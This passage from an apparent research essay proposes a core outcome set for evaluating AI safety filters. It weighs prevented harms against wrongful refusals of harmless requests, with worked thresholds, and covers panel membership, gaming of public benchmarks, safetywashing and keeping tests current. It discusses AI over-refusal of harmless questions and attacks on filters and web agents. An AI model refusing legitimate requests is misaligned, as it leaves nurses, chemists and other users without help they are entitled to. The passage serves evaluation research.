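| Harms prevented | 24 | 18 |
| Extra refusals of harmless requests | 891 | 99 |
| Extra refusals per harm prevented | 37 | 5.5 |

A paper that reported only harmful compliance would favour A. Choosing between the filters requires a judgement about how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harm. Call that number w. In units of refusals, the net benefit of A is 24w − 891, and the net benefit of B is 18w − 99. A is better when

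24w − 891 > 18w − 99,

which simplifies to w > 132. B is the better choice when w is between 5.5 and 132. Below 5.5, even B does more damage than good, and the service would be better off with no filter.

Few people would accept 132 wrongful refusals to prevent one more harmful response if the typical harm is an insulting poem, but many would accept far more if it is a set of working instructions for a weapon. Wrongful refusals also differ in severity. One user may rephrase a question and get an answer in seconds, while another gives up on an urgent medical question.

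The answer also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, A would be better only when w exceeded 1,332. If 1,000 were harmful, the threshold would be 12. A public chatbot and a service under constant attack could therefore correctly choose different filters based on the same results.

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful requests than this service receives. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, such as JailbreakBench, the same rates would favour A whenever w exceeded 1.33. Researchers who combined harms and refusals into one score on such a test could easily recommend the wrong filter for ordinary traffic. Reporting the rates separately lets readers redo the calculation for their own service.

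The calculation assumes one attempt per harmful request. If attackers made 50 independent attempts at each harmful goal, and these rates applied to each attempt, they would achieve about 95.5% of their goals against A and 99.8% against B. The set therefore needs to include harmful compliance and robustness as separate outcomes.

### Who should vote

The people who choose a core set's outcomes decide which losses every paper must count, even if the set doesn't fix the value of w. Safety researchers, who spend much of their time on attacks, may give over-refusal a low priority, while nurses, chemists and security staff may rank it higher because their ordinary questions can sound dangerous. A panel would also need people exposed to misuse, companies that build or buy filters, and evaluators who know what the tests cost.

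Existing benchmarks have drawn on a narrower group of people. The working group behind AILuminate was open to anyone, but most of its members were researchers and engineers. They chose the hazards by consensus, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge there was no public comment period.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large Delphi exercise is feasible in this field. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks and judged who was vulnerable to them and who was responsible for addressing them. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. However, only 163 (20%) of the 826 people invited through the two channels that the researchers could track took part.

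For vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to equal it. Of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A panel on outcomes might likewise agree quickly about harmful compliance and argue much longer about text quality.

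The study is weaker evidence about whether people would agree on outcomes for a filter. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safety measures work, what they cost or what side effects they have. They also attribute much of the disagreement about responsibility to differences in values, which more data would not settle. More data would not settle a disagreement among panellists about the value of w either.

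The panel's membership would also have to change. Participants needed relevant professional experience or a record of research, and 79% came from Europe or North America. They judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the study did not recruit people to represent either group. Counting users' votes separately, as some medical panels do with patients' votes, would show when a majority of specialists had outvoted them.

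### Different uses for the same set

No single list of harms suits every use. Sexual content may be acceptable in an application for adults but not in one for children, and the misuse risks of a coding assistant differ from those of a medical chatbot. A core set could therefore require some tests that are irrelevant to a product and omit the ones that matter most for it.

AILuminate partly solves this problem by treating most hazards as a minimum for every system but letting users leave out two that depend on context, sexual content and specialised advice. A core outcome set could similarly keep the seven outcomes fixed and add modules for particular uses. A module for AI agents that use software tools might measure harmful actions as well as harmful text. Maple, Yucel and colleagues point to WASP, a test of web agents that distinguishes attacks that only divert an agent from those that achieve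 the attacker's goal. A developer could use that distinction to see whether a safeguard stops an attack early or only limits the damage.

Researchers should name the intended use and its modules before testing, so that they cannot publish results only for the modules in which a filter did best. Maple, Yucel and colleagues similarly say that creators of benchmarks that inform purchasing, release decisions or regulation should explain why they included or excluded each attack and hazard.

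### Gaming the targets

Developers can train a filter on public prompts, and they can also build a public judge into it. JailbreakBench forbids attackers and defenders from using its judge in their submissions. AILuminate's developers keep the official prompts and the details of its judge secret, hold prompts in reserve, and can permanently ban systems whose developers break the rules.

Keeping attacks secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Chao and colleagues publish their attack prompts so that other researchers can reproduce the tests, while Maple, Yucel and colleagues let only approved auditors and researchers see the attacks.

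A core set could use both public and hidden items. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable group of test items with new hidden ones, dated releases and regular checks against human judgement or real tasks. If a filter did much worse on the hidden items than on the public ones, and older filters did not, readers would have reason to suspect that its developers had tuned it to the public items. Somebody would have to fund this and remain independent of the developers, a substantial commitment for a field with many small research groups.

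Measuring over-refusal alongside harmful compliance makes the harmful compliance score harder to game. Developers could still tune a filter to all the published tests at once, so adding outcomes does not remove the need for hidden test items.

### When safety scores track capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. But a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also be uncorrelated with capability.

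The relationship may differ for resistance to repeated attacks. Ulurmak and Kurban compared capability with robustness across 100 attempts in their ten models and could not determine whether the two were related. Their published scores give a correlation of about 0.23, but with so few models the true value could range from moderately negative to strongly positive. Some of the scores are also estimates.

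This objection is weaker for studies of interventions than for rankings of models. When researchers test the same model with and without a filter, the model's capability is the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference. But a guardrail built on a newer language model may outperform an older one because the underlying model is better, even if the method is no better. Researchers who want to credit the method should compare methods on the same underlying model. A developer who only wants the safest product may not care which one made the difference.

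### Keeping a set current

Tests can become outdated within a year or two. JailbreakBench's standard models are Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By default, it cuts off responses after 150 tokens, which is too short for the reasoning many current models write before answering. The best model in HELM Safety scored 0.981 on HarmBench without an added attack, which leaves almost no room for an intervention to improve the score.

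Organisers should check whether each test still separates strong interventions from weak ones and replace it when it does not, because a test's age alone is a poor guide to when it needs replacing. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 had become poor at distinguishing the best models. This was true of 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

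The list of outcomes can change more slowly than the tests. Whether a filter blocks harmless questions will matter for as long as people use filters, even though XSTest has become too easy for many current models. A panel could review the outcomes every few years while a smaller technical group updates the prompts, judges and attacks more often. AILuminate's rules require developers to state the benchmark's version and to label results from retired versions as obsolete. A core set would need a less strict rule, because old results remain useful as a record. When organisers replace a test, they could run a few well-known interventions on both versions so readers can tell how much of a change in scores comes from the change of test.
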